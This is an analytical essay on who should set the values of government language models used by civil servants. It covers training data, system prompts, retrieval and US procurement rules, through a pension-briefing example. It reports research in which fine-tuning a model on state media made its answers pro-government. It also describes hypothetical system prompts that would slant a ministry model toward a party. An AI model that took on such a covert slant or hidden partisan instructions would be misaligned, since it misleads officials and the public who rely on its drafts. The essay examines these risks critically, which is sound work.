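# Whose values should a government's own language model carry when it serves civil servants?

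## What a state-customized model is and where its values come from

A large language model is a computer program that writes text in response to requests. Its developer first trains it on vast amounts of text, mostly from the web, and then trains it further to answer helpfully and follow certain rules. A state-customized model is a language model that a government has adapted for its own staff through extra training, standing instructions, filters, a chosen set of documents or the terms of a contract. Officials use such models mostly for paperwork. Open Magazine's *Maharashtra Puts AI to Work* lists the tasks planned in that Indian state: researching policy, drafting notes and replies, translating, summarising government schemes, analysing data and making old scanned files searchable.

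Even a policy note that doesn't sound political has to put some facts first and leave others out, and a model that drafts thousands of notes may lean the same way in most of them. "Values" here means the standing preferences that show in a model's output: the evidence it uses, the words it favors, and the things it declines to write. They can arise without anyone choosing them.

Large numbers of government workers already use language models. GenAI.mil, the US Department of War's platform, had 1.7 million users in a workforce of 3 million, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in September in *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access to ...*. In November 2025, Singapore's digital ministry told Parliament that about 80% of the country's 150,000 public officers had used its chatbot, Pair Chat (MDDI, 2025). About 100,000 Japanese officials had access to a system named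 Gennai on 29 May 2026, according to AiSeek's *Government AI 'Gennai' launches large-scale pilot for about 180,000 officials* (2026). Longgang, a district of Shenzhen, connected the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 to its systems for over 20,000 civil servants in February 2025, according to Shenzhen Daily's *DeepSeek-powered services accelerate smart governance* (2025). Maharashtra approved a tool for around 2,500 officials in August 2026, and Monaco plans an assistant for all its public employees from 2027, according to Brodie (2026), in *AI assistant planned for every government employee in Monaco by 2027*. These figures can't be added together, because some count people who have tried a tool and others count people who may use it.

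### State, government, party and civil service

"The government" can mean at least four bodies, and much of the argument turns on keeping them apart.

The state is the lasting legal body that signs the contracts, owns the archives and owes the pensions, whoever wins the next election. The government of the day is the ministers now lawfully in office. The ruling party is the organisation those ministers come from, with its own members and programme. In a one-party state, the party also has authority over the ministers and requires officials to uphold the party line. In some monarchies, a ruling house does the same. The civil service is the permanent staff, which in many countries serves ministers of any party and expects to brief their successors.

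Ministers, their party, career officials and the state usually want the same thing from a document, but they can want different things when a reform is contested. Ministers want the reform carried out and their party wants to win the argument, while career officials may want advice that a minister from the other side could also have relied on. The state, if one can speak of its interest at all, needs a record that will still withstand scrutiny in twenty years. "The government's own model" therefore does not specify whose model it is. A party adviser, a minister's private office, a digital agency or a supplier could have written its instructions, and the official using it would probably see no difference.

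### The pension briefing

Suppose an official in a social affairs ministry asks the ministry's model for a two-page briefing on raising the pension age, which the government supports and the opposition rejects. The official needs a briefing rather than a speech, and it should be short enough for a minister to read in the car.

A two-page draft has room for perhaps 900 words. It could open with longer lives and the rising cost of pensions, or with builders and nurses who become physically unable to work before the new retirement age. It could compare raising the age with alternatives, such as higher contributions or smaller payments, or discuss only the raise.

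A model's values can skew this draft through the selection of evidence, as when it cites the finance ministry's forecast but not an equally sound university study. They can also affect framing, since the same bill can be described as "securing pensions" or "making people work longer". Omission goes further than selection by removing a whole consideration, such as the gap in life expectancy between rich and poor. The model can also refuse to set out the opposition's case, for example, or to recommend an option. A refusal is easy to notice, but an omission is the hardest to catch because the reader would have to know already what was missing.

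### The layers at which values enter

The system's final answer depends on eight layers. The times in the table are rough estimates for a new government that inherits a system already in use.

| Layer | Who controls it | Who can see it | How soon a new government could change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training data | The developer, and indirectly everyone who publishes on the web | The developer; outsiders only if it publishes the data | Months, by training a new model |
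| Developer's post-training | The developer | The developer; customers get summaries | Only by persuading or replacing the developer |
| Government fine-tuning | The agency or its contractor | Those who hold the training examples | Days to weeks |
| System prompt | Developer, reseller and agency, each for its own part | Each author sees its own part; officials usually see none | Minutes, for the agency's part |
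| Retrieval collection | The agency that picks the documents | Its administrators; officials in part, where answers cite sources | Hours to days |
| Output filters | Vendor, agency or both | Their operators; officials notice only a block | Hours to days |
| Contract terms | The purchasing office and the vendor | The parties, and the public only sometimes | Months, often at renewal |
| The official's own prompt | The official | The official, and anyone who can read the logs | At once, through guidance to staff |

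**Pre-training data.** Pre-training is the first and long stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next word across a very large collection of text. The developer assembles the collection, but states write some of the text in it. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, compared a public training collection with media that the Chinese state had scripted or curated. They found matches in 3.1 million documents, 1.64% of the Chinese-language total, and in up to 24% of the documents that mention political leaders or institutions. They then trained Llama 2, an older open model, further on such media. After as few as 6,400 documents, it gave a more pro-government answer than the original model nearly 80% of the time when asked in Chinese. Across 37 countries, they also found more regime-friendly answers in the national language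 where the press is less free, though this is only a correlation.

A model's exposure to state media depends heavily on language. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) found that state media make up between 0.2% and 0.6% of the English web text they examined, but 7.8% of the Belarusian and 17.8% of the Uyghur. A high share need not mean propaganda, since the share for Norwegian Nynorsk is 7.7% and all of it comes from outlets with editorial independence. Still, a model that drafts the pension briefing in a small language may have learned much of its vocabulary for the subject from one broadcaster. The balance between independent and controlled outlets can also shift without anyone intending it. Among state-media pages in English, the share from editorially controlled outlets reached 93% in 2025, and Li and colleagues attribute the latest jump mainly to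 independent publishers blocking web crawlers. A newly elected government inherits these influences, including whatever state outlets published under its predecessors.

Developers sometimes make political choices openly at this layer. *TildeOpen LLM* (Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues, 2026) describes a model for 34 European languages from the Latvian company Tilde. Tilde blocked web domains that European authorities ban for spreading propaganda, sorted the remaining Russian text into 200 topics, and deleted topics whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT matters. The topic filter removed about 5% of the Russian documents. Such a filter can remove a Russian dissident's essay on the war along with the Kremlin's version. A developer has to retrain the model to change such a choice fully. Training Tilde's model took about 1.5 million processor-hours, or roughly eighty days of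 continuous work on 768 processors.

**The developer's post-training.** After pre-training, the developer uses chosen examples and ratings to teach the model how to answer, when to hedge and what to refuse. A model trained for balance on disputed politics will tend to write a pension briefing that gives both sides and perhaps makes no recommendation. The minister cannot change that tendency directly. *Prompt Governance?* (2026) describes a hierarchy in which model providers set baseline rules that customers and users cannot override; OpenAI uses the term "chain of command" in the published rules for its models. The developer can change this training at any time. Developers often replace commercial versions within months to about a year, according to *Buy versus Build an LLM* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026). A ministry's drafts may therefore shift in tone in the middle of a parliament without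 any minister deciding that they should.

A government can customize a finished model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on chosen examples. This changes the model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, and takes far less computing than training a new model from scratch. According to figures collected by Lu and colleagues, training the Swiss public model Apertus took about 6 million processor-hours on 4,096 chips, or around two months. A Singapore-backed team adapted a smaller Google model to Southeast Asian languages in 1,350 processor-hours on eight chips, or about a week, and lighter tuning can take less.

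If a ministry trains a model on past briefings that ministers liked, the model may learn more than house style. It could learn to put a policy's savings first and its effect on manual workers last, because the old briefings did. A predecessor's preferences would then shape the next minister's briefings. Nobody could identify those preferences from the model's weights, but they would be visible in the training examples if someone had kept them.

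A system prompt is a set of standing instructions placed before every conversation, usually unseen by the user. There is rarely just one. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026) distinguishes the provider's instructions, those of the organisation that deploys the model, and the settings left to users, who can neither inspect nor modify the levels above them. *Prompt Governance?* notes that the actors who contribute instructions also lack full visibility into one another's constraints.

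A single sentence of instruction could be enough to change how the pension briefing treats the opposition's objections. "Treat announced government policy as settled" would tend to reduce them to a closing line or leave them out, while "On contested measures, give the best case on each side" would tend to restore them. Either instruction takes a minute to type, and the finished draft doesn't show which one was used.

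**The retrieval collection.** Retrieval means fetching documents from a chosen collection for the model to answer from. *Sovereign AI-based Public Services are Viable and Affordable* (Branco, Gomes and colleagues, 2026) describes a retrieval system built on the pages of Portugal's public-services portal. A search program ranks the pages by relevance to the question. The model then receives one block of text containing the system instructions, the question and at most the three top-ranked documents out of about 2,300.

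The contents of the collection matter as much as the ranking. Pair, the chatbot from Singapore's Open Government Products team, lets officers search Hansard (the record of parliamentary debates), Supreme Court judgments, legislation, their own files and the web. A pension briefing drawn from Hansard can include what opposition members said in the chamber, which a briefing drawn only from ministry papers would probably omit. In June 2026 the Pentagon's artificial intelligence office (CDAO, 2026) moved the department's policy-search service into GenAI.mil, which gives that model the department's own documents to work from.

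Li and colleagues tested how much the choice of sources affects a model's answers. They gave four models articles from claimants' state media, then asked which country owns each of 251 disputed territories. Articles from one country moved the answers toward that country's claims. Pooling the media of all claimants made the answers more consistent across languages, but those answers agreed least often with Wikipedia, which the study used to measure accuracy. A ministry uses the same mechanism when it chooses its model's sources, but the size of the effect may not carry over, because the models were old by 2026 and the questions were about territory rather than pensions.

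An **output filter** is a separate program that checks requests or answers and blocks some of them. Singapore is testing a new suite of AI tools that automatically checks both for offensive language, and its security layers stay in place when the government switches to another company's model, according to HCAMag's *New AI tool suite for Singapore's public officers underway*. A rule in a filter can therefore remain in force after the model is replaced. Branco and colleagues used a related check in which their system decides whether a question belongs to its subject before answering and, if it does not, tells the user that the question is outside its expertise. A filter for offensive language has little effect on answers about pensions. But if someone extended it to block party names or mentions of strikes, an official who asked how the unions had responded would get a refusal or a briefing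 that left out the unions.

**Contract terms** determine which model writes the briefing, which uses the vendor forbids, and which of the other layers the government may inspect. Vought (2025), as director of the White House budget office, set the US rules in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*. Agencies must ask a vendor for its acceptable-use policy, summary documents about the model, user guides, and a channel for complaints. They may ask for more, including system prompts, filters, bias tests, and changes made by a reseller or to satisfy a foreign government. Where practicable, they should avoid demanding the weights. Agencies therefore don't have to request the system prompt, even though it is the easiest layer to alter. Hickok (2026), writing for the legal site Lawfare, objected that the policy allows vendors to evaluate themselves and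 puts existing contracts under weak scrutiny.

Contracts also change slowly. Vought told agencies to amend existing ones only "to the extent practicable", and at the latest before extending them. The General Services Administration, the US government's purchasing agency, has been drafting a standard clause. An earlier version required commercial efforts to keep a system a "neutral, nonpartisan tool" and let the government suspend a failing system and seek to recover the costs of removing it, according to JD Supra's *GSA Proposes New Contract Clause Focused on the Government Use of AI*. By June 2026 the agency had capped those costs and added written notice and a chance to correct the fault before termination for cause, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). Even a presidential order to drop a supplier can take months to carry out.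 In February 2026 Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the models of Anthropic, a US developer in dispute with the Pentagon over permitted uses, and Quiroz-Gutierrez gives the end of September as the latest date for finishing.

**The official's own prompt.** "Make the case for raising the pension age" and "assess the proposal to raise the pension age" will produce different drafts from the same system. Officials sometimes choose the model too. GenAI.mil now offers versions of Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok side by side, which the Air Force's Personnel Center says, in *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*, gives users "a first, second and third opinion". Comparing three drafts of the pension briefing would at least show an official where the models disagree.

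Instructions written at this layer can also come to work like those in the layers above it. MDDI counted over 20,000 custom chatbots that Singapore's officers had made for particular tasks, such as guidance on budgets and procurement. When colleagues start to rely on one of these chatbots, the wording a middle-ranking official chose becomes a standing instruction for them too. A minister who rewrote the central system prompt would not change that wording.

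### Buying and building

How many of these layers a government can reach depends on how it got the model. Lu and colleagues, some of whom worked on the Swiss and Singaporean projects, describe a range of routes. The cheapest is to pay for each request to a company's model over the internet. A ministry can also buy a private copy, whose version does not change unexpectedly, or take an open model, whose weights anyone may download, and tune it on national material. The most expensive route is to train a model from scratch. Governments can also combine routes, for example by fine-tuning a licensed commercial model themselves or by having a purchased model answer from a state-owned collection.

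Lu and colleagues argue for building a model partly because of values. A model influences how people frame an issue and which conclusions seem reasonable, so a government that rents one may give up control over subjects like history and national identity. They argue that an institution that owns its model can keep the model's values consistent with local culture and national norms. This is plausible for a model trained from scratch but less so for a tuned one, which keeps much of what its original developer put in. They acknowledge that developers of most "open-source" models publish the weights without full details of the training data. They also leave open who decides what the national norms are. The pension age, for example, divides parliament into a majority and a minority, so there is no single national norm on it.

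The layers are easier to inspect when a government builds the system itself. Branco and colleagues compared their own chatbot with the one that a large technology company supplies for the Portuguese portal. The only technical detail they could learn about the purchased service was that it retrieves from the portal's pages. They could describe their own down to the number of documents per answer, and it ran on a single machine with affordable consumer-grade graphics processors. They conclude that a small open model can match the purchased service on well-defined tasks of this kind. But their chatbot answers citizens' questions about things like passports and housing applications, and writing a briefing on a disputed reform is a much harder task.

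Governments that advertise "sovereign" AI usually mean control over data and systems rather than over the model's values. Sarvam AI, which supplies Maharashtra, promises that data will stay in India and that the state can inspect the systems. Monaco will start on a platform in France and plans to move to its own cloud in 2028. These arrangements protect files from foreign access, but they don't change the slant of a pension briefing. A model's slant stays the same whether it runs on a server in France or Monaco, until somebody changes its training, instructions or documents.

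## The view that the elected government should decide

On this view, elected ministers should choose a model's instructions and documents, because voters can remove a minister whose decisions they dislike, such as raising the pension age. Voters have no such power over a foreign software company, an engineer who edits the system prompt, or the web pages from which a model learned its vocabulary. If any of these tilts a ministry's briefings against a reform, policy may shift in a way that no election can correct.

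On this view, elections decide who sets policy. Ministers cannot write every letter or read every file, so officials do most of the work in their name and under their authority. A tool that officials use can't have more authority than they do. A model that resists a minister's lawful priorities therefore has no more standing than an official who does the same, and arguably less, since a parliamentary committee can summon the official and ask for reasons. People who hold this view regard such resistance as power without a mandate, even when the model's preferences are humane and well informed.

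Supporters of this view value what political scientists call responsiveness, the readiness of officials to carry out the elected leadership's priorities. Two of the view's best-known texts, one written for officials and one about presidents, date from 1985.

### Armstrong and Moe

In February 1985 a British jury acquitted Clive Ponting, a defence official who had sent an opposition member of parliament papers about the sinking of an Argentine cruiser in the Falklands War. The judge had told the jurors that the interests of the state were the policies of the government then in power. Later that month Sir Robert Armstrong, then head of the Home Civil Service, took much the same position as the judge in a note called *The Duties and Responsibilities of Civil Servants in Relation to Ministers*, usually known as the Armstrong Memorandum. He wrote that the civil service has "no constitutional personality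 or responsibility separate from" the government of the day, and that an official's first duty is to the minister in charge of the department.

Before a minister decides, officials owe the minister all the relevant information and their honest advice, including advice the minister won't like. Once the minister has decided, they must carry out the decision with the same energy whether or not they agree with it. Armstrong held that officials breached their duty if they withheld information or delayed a decision because they disagreed with it.

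Both halves of Armstrong's account apply to a model. Suppose the minister is still choosing between a higher pension age and higher contributions. A model that leaves out a university study because it weakens the minister's favourite option fails the minister, who will hear about the study from the opposition instead. Once the minister has chosen, a model that reopens the question in every speech draft also fails. Responsiveness in Armstrong's sense is therefore very different from flattery. A single system prompt also can't serve a policy for its whole life, because "Treat announced government policy as settled" suits the months after a decision but does harm whenever ministers want to reconsider.

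In *The Politicized Presidency*, the American political scientist Terry Moe argued that voters hold a president responsible for the performance of the whole government, although the president directly controls only a small part of it. Presidents therefore have limited use for neutral competence, the ideal of expert, non-partisan service to any lawful government. They want "responsive competence", and pursue it by placing loyal appointees throughout the agencies and drawing decisions into the White House. Moe traced this to the incentives of the office, so he expected it from presidents of either party.

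Moe mostly explained this behaviour rather than recommending it. His account predicts that leaders will want to control a ministry's language model as soon as they notice that it matters. Control would also be much easier than it was in 1985. Loyal appointees take months to recruit, may know less than the people they replace, and sometimes adopt their agency's views. A line in a system prompt takes a minute to write, immediately reaches every official who uses the model, and leaves the expertise in place. People who favour responsiveness to elected leaders can see this as the solution to an old problem, though those who thought the slowness of appointments protected the public will see it as a loss.

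The government's electoral mandate is probably the weakest part of the argument. Voters choose among a few parties with long programmes, and someone who voted for a party's tax cuts may oppose the pension reform in the same manifesto. Holders of the view can reply that nobody elected the others who might choose the model's values, such as vendors and engineers. That seems a good answer when the dispute is over which policy to adopt, but it is a poor one on questions of fact. Winning an election entitles a minister to raise the pension age, for example, but doesn't improve the minister's estimate of how many builders can keep working into their late sixties.

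### Answering questions in the Diet

Some official writing cannot be neutral. On 29 October 2026 Japan gave about 180,000 officials access to a trial tool for drafting answers to questions in the Diet, its parliament. The tool is part of Gennai, the government's AI system. Diet members often send ministries their questions only the evening before, and officials work late drafting the minister's answers, each of which commits the government. If an opposition member asks why the government wants people to work longer, a draft that weighs both sides and leaves the matter open is a bad one, but it would be worse for the draft to reflect the developer's opinion of pension reform, because the minister would then be speaking for a company.

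Even in an answer to parliament, the minister's position doesn't determine everything in the text. Parliament relies on the figures, and an answer that contradicts what the same minister said earlier will quickly cause trouble. An official would want the tool to retrieve earlier answers for consistency. But after a change of government, many of those answers would come from the defeated ministers, and a tool that copied them would express the previous cabinet's positions.

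### Executive Order 14319 and its memorandum

The United States has gone furthest in writing rules about the politics of the models its officials use. On 23 July 2025, Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025). It allows agency heads to buy only language models developed according to two "Unbiased AI Principles". The first, truth-seeking, requires models to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritize accuracy and scientific inquiry, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is missing or conflicts. The second, ideological neutrality, requires "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that do not manipulate answers in favor of an ideological dogma. Developers must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into the output unless the user has prompted those judgments or can readily see them.

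Five months later, the White House budget office turned the order into instructions for agencies in memorandum M-26-04, which Vought signed on 11 December 2025. The memorandum repeats the principles almost word for word, but it differs from the order in several ways.

| Point | Executive Order 14319 | M-26-04 |
|---|---|---|
| Dogma named in the neutrality principle | "such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion) | None |
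| Partisan judgments that a developer may build in | Those the user prompts or can readily see | The same |
| National security systems | The budget office makes exceptions "as appropriate" | Exempt, with encouragement to comply where practicable |
| System prompt | A vendor may disclose it to show openness about ideological judgments | Agencies may ask for it but need not |
| Remedy | Termination after a reasonable time to fix the fault, with removal costs charged to the vendor | Agencies make the requirements a condition of eligibility and payment, which supports termination for default |
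| Models that agencies build themselves | The budget office lists factors for deciding whether the principles apply | Agencies document training, tests, controls and user feedback |
| Duration | Until a president revokes it | Two years, unless the budget director decides otherwise |

The omission of "such as DEI" from the memorandum has limited importance because the memorandum carries out the order and cannot repeal it, but it does affect how a contracting officer reads the rule. Axios' *White House issues federal agency guidance against "woke" AI* (2025) pointed out that the word "woke" appears in the guidance only where Vought cites the order's title, and that the rest resembles the way the government handles high-risk contracts.

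M-26-04 does not ban any model by name. It mainly requires vendors to supply information, but the four items that every vendor must supply reveal fairly little about a model's politics. The most useful of them is the complaints channel, which officials can use to tell the vendor about answers that break the principles. Agencies also had until 11 March 2026 to set up their own process for such reports.

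Most of what an auditor would want to know is in the optional tier. There, an agency can ask about system prompts and filters, what the developer did in training to affect factual accuracy, whether any training took place abroad, and how the model performed in the vendor's tests with matched prompts from opposed political sides. Kraus (2025) noted in *OMB Releases Guidance on Trump’s ‘Woke AI’ Executive Order* that the item on changes made for other governments covers American states as well as foreign countries. A vendor that had adjusted its model for a state anti-discrimination law might therefore have to tell a federal agency.

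The exemption for national security covers only systems that US law defines by their function, such as intelligence work or the command of forces. The definition leaves out routine administrative applications, so a chatbot that drafts personnel notices for the Pentagon is not exempt just because soldiers use it. For systems that do qualify, this memorandum does not require agencies to follow either principle, even the one on truthfulness.

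### From the order to the contracts

An order of this kind has force only through the wording of contracts, which kept changing in 2026. In March, the General Services Administration (GSA) published the first draft of its standard clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). The draft named DEI as an example of a dogma and barred contractors from encoding partisan or ideological judgments in the system's output. It dropped the exception for judgments that the user prompts or can see. Read literally, the clause would leave a vendor unsure whether it could lawfully sell a model trained to write a speech defending the administration's pension policy, even if an official asked for one.

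Another provision of that draft comes closer to the elected-government view than anything in Trump's order. It would have barred the system from refusing to produce an output because of the vendor's own discretionary policies, and would have let the government use the system for any lawful purpose. Contractors would also have had to follow, on request and as far as possible, any AI directives the budget office issued during the contract. The White House could then have changed their duties without a new negotiation.

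In May the Department of Energy wrote its own clause, set out in its acquisition letter on M-26-04 (2026), which makes neutrality more testable. Unless a user explicitly asks for a particular perspective, the model's default answers must not promote or disadvantage any party, ideology or viewpoint. The contractor must test for systematic bias on question sets that the government defines or approves, using opposed prompt pairs where feasible, and must check again every year. If the department finds a material failure, it sends a written notice and sets a period for correction. After that it can withhold payment, suspend functions, record the failure in the contractor's performance history or terminate the contract. The letter doesn't cover the contracts under which outside organisations manage and operate the department's sites, which it leaves to later guidance.

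The GSA's second draft, issued in June, no longer mentioned DEI and dropped both the any-lawful-purpose licence and the ban on refusals. But it was stricter on neutrality, according to Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026) in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*. It would require contractors to "ensure" compliance, whereas the March draft had required only commercial efforts. It also listed ways ideological content might enter a system, including the choice of training data, fine-tuning, retrieval sources and system prompts. Pullin and colleagues advised contractors to examine how their systems handle politically sensitive questions, since following their ordinary commercial practice would no longer excuse a failure.

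The contractors' trade coalition objected to the rule, telling the GSA that companies which merely operate someone else's model "cannot as a general matter guarantee model neutrality", as Will (2026) reported in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*. Palantir, a data-analysis company that offers other developers' models on its platform, asked the agency to withdraw the entire rule.

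The final clause, which took effect on 19 October, gave the contractors much of what they wanted. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, found that the phrase "unbiased AI principles" had mostly disappeared, along with the ban on partisan judgments. Contractors must now use "reasonable efforts" to build a model that prioritizes accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity when asked for facts or analysis. They must report within seven days any material change that materially increases bias. If the government terminates for cause, the contractor's liability for removal costs is capped at 25% of the order concerned.

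In other respects the government's position is at least as strong as before. It may run automated tests for "unsolicited ideological content" and any other factor it chooses. It may also suspend the model at any time, whereas the June draft allowed suspension only until the vendor had fixed the problem. The clause overrides conflicting terms of service, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026). The GSA planned to add the clause on 6 November to the Schedule contracts through which many agencies buy.

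### Two readings of the order

Trump's order presents itself as removing a bias that somebody else put in, and there is a reasonable case for reading it this way. It cites an image generator that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and American founders, and another model that refused to celebrate the achievements of white people but celebrated those of others. A government that buys a tool for factual work has good reason to reject one that falsifies history, whatever the motive. As written, the two principles also favor neither side. A model that favored Republicans would violate the Energy Department's clause as much as one that favored Democrats, and an official who wants a one-sided draft can still ask for it.

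On the other reading, the order lets the executive define neutrality and then buy models that fit its definition. The order's description of DEI supports this reading. It includes distorting facts about race or sex and discriminating by race or sex, which almost anyone would call faults in a model. But it also includes "incorporation of concepts like" critical race theory, unconscious bias and systemic racism. Researchers and courts argue over these concepts, and a model can't explain the argument without using them. The order names no dogma from the political right, and Axios reported that David Sacks, then Trump's chief adviser on AI, had described DEI as the main target.

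The later texts removed most of this language but did not settle who applies it. Corynne McSherry, legal director of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, objected that the final GSA clause does not define "unsolicited ideological content". She told Will (2026), in *‘Hallelujah’*, that officials could decide that some content is ideological and refuse to deal with its maker. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought even the duty of accuracy and objectivity left some room to pressure a vendor, though much less than the earlier drafts had. Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, welcomed the cuts and took them as a sign of how unworkable the requirement had been, technically and contractually.

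Each reading describes a different part of the arrangement. Over fifteen months, the written standard has moved from targeting a named enemy towards imposing a general duty of accuracy, and a different administration could accept most of it. Throughout, the executive has kept the power to decide when a vendor has failed. Agencies choose the questions, run the tests and suspend the model. By its own terms, the order also creates no right that anyone could enforce against the government in court, so an opposition party that found the Pentagon's chatbot slanted could not sue under it.

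Supporters of this view see nothing scandalous in this, because somebody must decide what counts as bias and a president has at least won an election. But the tools are supposed to be neutral and nonpartisan under the order, and a president is an odd judge of that when he is a party to the dispute. To be consistent, supporters would also have to accept the next president having the same power, and that president might tell testers to treat doubts about climate change as unsolicited ideology.

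### Whether a visible prompt could carry a party line

The order might not forbid a partisan system prompt, because it makes an exception for judgments that a user can readily see. For example, a ministry could instruct its model to "explain pension policy as the governing party sees it, and describe the opposition's plan as unaffordable," and let anyone at the ministry read that instruction by clicking a link beside the chat window.

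If the vendor wrote the instruction, the neutrality principle can be read as either allowing or forbidding it. The ban on encoding partisan judgments would seem to allow it, because the judgment is readily accessible to the user. The order's instructions to the budget office support this reading, since they let vendors meet the duty of openness by disclosing a system prompt. But the sentence before the ban requires a neutral, nonpartisan tool, without exception, and a tool that openly takes a party's side is hardly nonpartisan. One could reply that the order forbids only answers that "manipulate", and that nobody manipulates a reader who can see the instruction. In practice, the agency head would choose between these readings.

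If the agency wrote the instruction, the order hardly applies. The ban covers developers, and the duties on agencies concern what they buy. M-26-04 even lists customizable system instructions among the features an agency may want from a vendor. It calls for documentation when an agency develops its own model, but sets no comparable duty when an agency adds a few lines to a purchased one. The order and memorandum therefore restrict suppliers much more than the government, which is consistent with the idea that elected leaders should decide but not with a promise of neutrality to the public. Other US laws limit partisan work by federal employees and might apply to the author of such a prompt.

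The contract clauses would treat such a prompt differently. A visible prompt from the vendor would violate the Energy Department's clause, because the official has not explicitly asked for the party's perspective. If the department itself told the contractor to install the prompt, the contractor could not follow both the instruction and the clause. The GSA's March draft would have forbidden the vendor's version. The GSA's final clause has no such ban and requires only reasonable efforts at accuracy and objectivity. It gives the right to test for ideological content to the government, which might have written the prompt itself.

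Visibility also protects fewer people than the exception suggests. The end user is the official using the model. A pensioner who receives a letter drafted under that prompt sees only the letter, and a minister's successor who finds the briefing in the files sees only the briefing.

### Serving the government without serving its party

People can believe the elected government should decide without defending that prompt. Armstrong's memorandum separates the two loyalties. Officials serve the government of the day, whatever its political colour, and must behave so that a future government of another party could trust them too. A ministry's model could follow the same rule.

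In the pension case, the government's work includes explaining the reform, drafting the bill, answering questions in parliament and rebutting a false claim about who will lose money. The party's work includes writing a leaflet that calls the opposition a threat to pensioners, testing slogans on swing voters and planning which towns the minister should visit before an election. The government's work helps carry out a decision that the minister has authority to make, while the party's work helps some politicians win votes against others. The public should not pay for the party's work, which party staff can do with a chatbot they buy themselves.

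Explaining government policy can be hard to separate from campaigning within a single document. "The opposition's plan would cost more than ours" can be a forecast or an election line, and it is often both. A workable rule might let the model compare the two plans when someone supplies figures for both, but have it decline to guess at the opposition's motives. Another test is whether the ministers' successors could use the same feature for their own policies. They could reuse an instruction to explain the current government's decisions, but not one that names a party.

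An elected government also needs to give reasons for its policies that hold up outside the ministry. American agencies have used AI in writing federal regulations while the Trump administration pursues an aggressive programme of deregulation, and Newhouse (2026), in *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions*, reported growing concern that AI could make their decisions harder to explain and defend. An agency that uses a model to make the case for repeal has done what the president asked, but if nobody there can explain why the model's output favoured one study over another, a court may still strike down the repeal and defeat the president's aim.

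### When the government changes

On this view, new ministers are entitled from their first day to the same service their predecessors had. The central system prompt is quick to rewrite, but the old government's preferences may remain in a fine-tuned model, in the retrieval collection and in the chatbots that individual officials built. A government that takes its own mandate seriously therefore has reason to keep political instructions in a visible prompt, where its successor can find and remove them, rather than train them into the model's weights.

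The American rules expire or can be changed on different schedules. M-26-04 lapses on 11 December 2027 unless the budget director decides otherwise, more than a year before the next presidential term begins in January 2029. The order stays in force until a president revokes it. The GSA issued its clause as a deviation from its ordinary regulations, so the clause remains policy until the agency rescinds it or completes formal rulemaking. Contracts already signed keep their terms until someone amends them. A new president could therefore revoke the order on the first day and still find vendors bound by clauses written to carry it out. The new administration would also inherit its predecessor's tests for ideological content, which it could misuse simply by changing the questions. An outside check at the handover would be the natural way to notice such misuse.

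### The pension briefing on this view

Suppose an official in the social affairs ministry asks for two pages on raising the pension age, which the government has already decided to do. A model that follows this view would open with the decision and explain that people are living longer and the cost of pensions is rising. It would use the finance ministry's forecast as its main figure, because the minister will have to defend that forecast in public. It wouldn't assess whether higher contributions would have been wiser, but if ministers had considered and rejected that option, it would include a sentence explaining why.

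About a third of the draft covers what opponents will argue. It mentions the university study that reaches a less alarming forecast and explains where the study's assumptions differ. It states that builders and nurses may be unable to work for longer, and that poorer people would have fewer years to enjoy a later pension. The draft includes the government's answer where there is one, such as an exemption for heavy work, and tells the minister where there isn't, because a minister who first hears an objection in a television interview has been badly served.

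The draft does not insult the opposition or advise on how to win its voters. If the minister's party adviser asks for an attack line, the model declines and leaves it to the party's staff.

Suppose the opposition then wins the election and cancels the reform. When the same official types the same request, the new draft opens with the builders and nurses, makes the case for the present pension age and includes a warning to the minister about the cost. It still includes the finance ministry's forecast and the university study, with the same numbers.

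## The view that the model should follow the ruling party or monarchy

Some constitutions give one party or one ruling family the leading role in the state. Article 1 of China's constitution defines the leadership of the Communist Party as the defining feature of Chinese socialism. The country's Civil Servant Law makes the Party's doctrine the guide for the whole service and forbids officials to spread statements that harm the Party's reputation. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) is a federation of seven monarchies. Its highest authority is a council of the seven rulers, and its national assembly is largely advisory.

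Supporters start from those texts. A Chinese official who drafts a policy note already has to follow the party line, so a model that treated the line as one opinion among several would do something its user is not allowed to do. Armstrong's distinction between serving the government and serving its party does not apply here, because nobody expects a government of another party. Supporters regard political neutrality as a custom of multi-party systems that a foreign developer has no right to introduce. They also argue that a party that expects to govern for decades must live with the results of its policies, so it has good reason to keep every county working to the same plan.

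A ruling party that has not won a contested election has to justify its authority by the constitution, its record and its claim to represent the whole people, while a monarchy relies on inheritance and tradition. Political philosophers have long disputed whether these grounds are enough, and language models add little to that dispute. The view's claims about security and accuracy are easier to examine.

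### Foreign assumptions as a security risk

Supporters argue that every model has political leanings, and that an American model's leanings are American. *CVC*, a paper presenting a large collection of Chinese value rules for training and testing models, criticizes current work in the field for "Western cultural bias" and for relying on rules that are not native to China.

Following the ruling party's line can matter even in routine documents. The CAICT's *Research Report on Governance Modernization in the Digital Age* (2023), from a think tank under China's industry ministry, has a table of governments that use language models. It lists Taiwan as "China's Taiwan", in Chinese, and calls the island's education ministry the region's oversight department for educational affairs. A model trained mostly on English text would probably write "Taiwan's Ministry of Education", and a Chinese official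 who approved that wording could get into serious trouble.

If a government fears that a foreign supplier might read its files or cut off the service, running an open model on its own machines is enough. It has a reason to train a model on a party's doctrine only if it worries about slant in the model's answers. Developers in democracies worry about slant too. Tilde, for example, removed Russian text about war and geopolitics from its training data.

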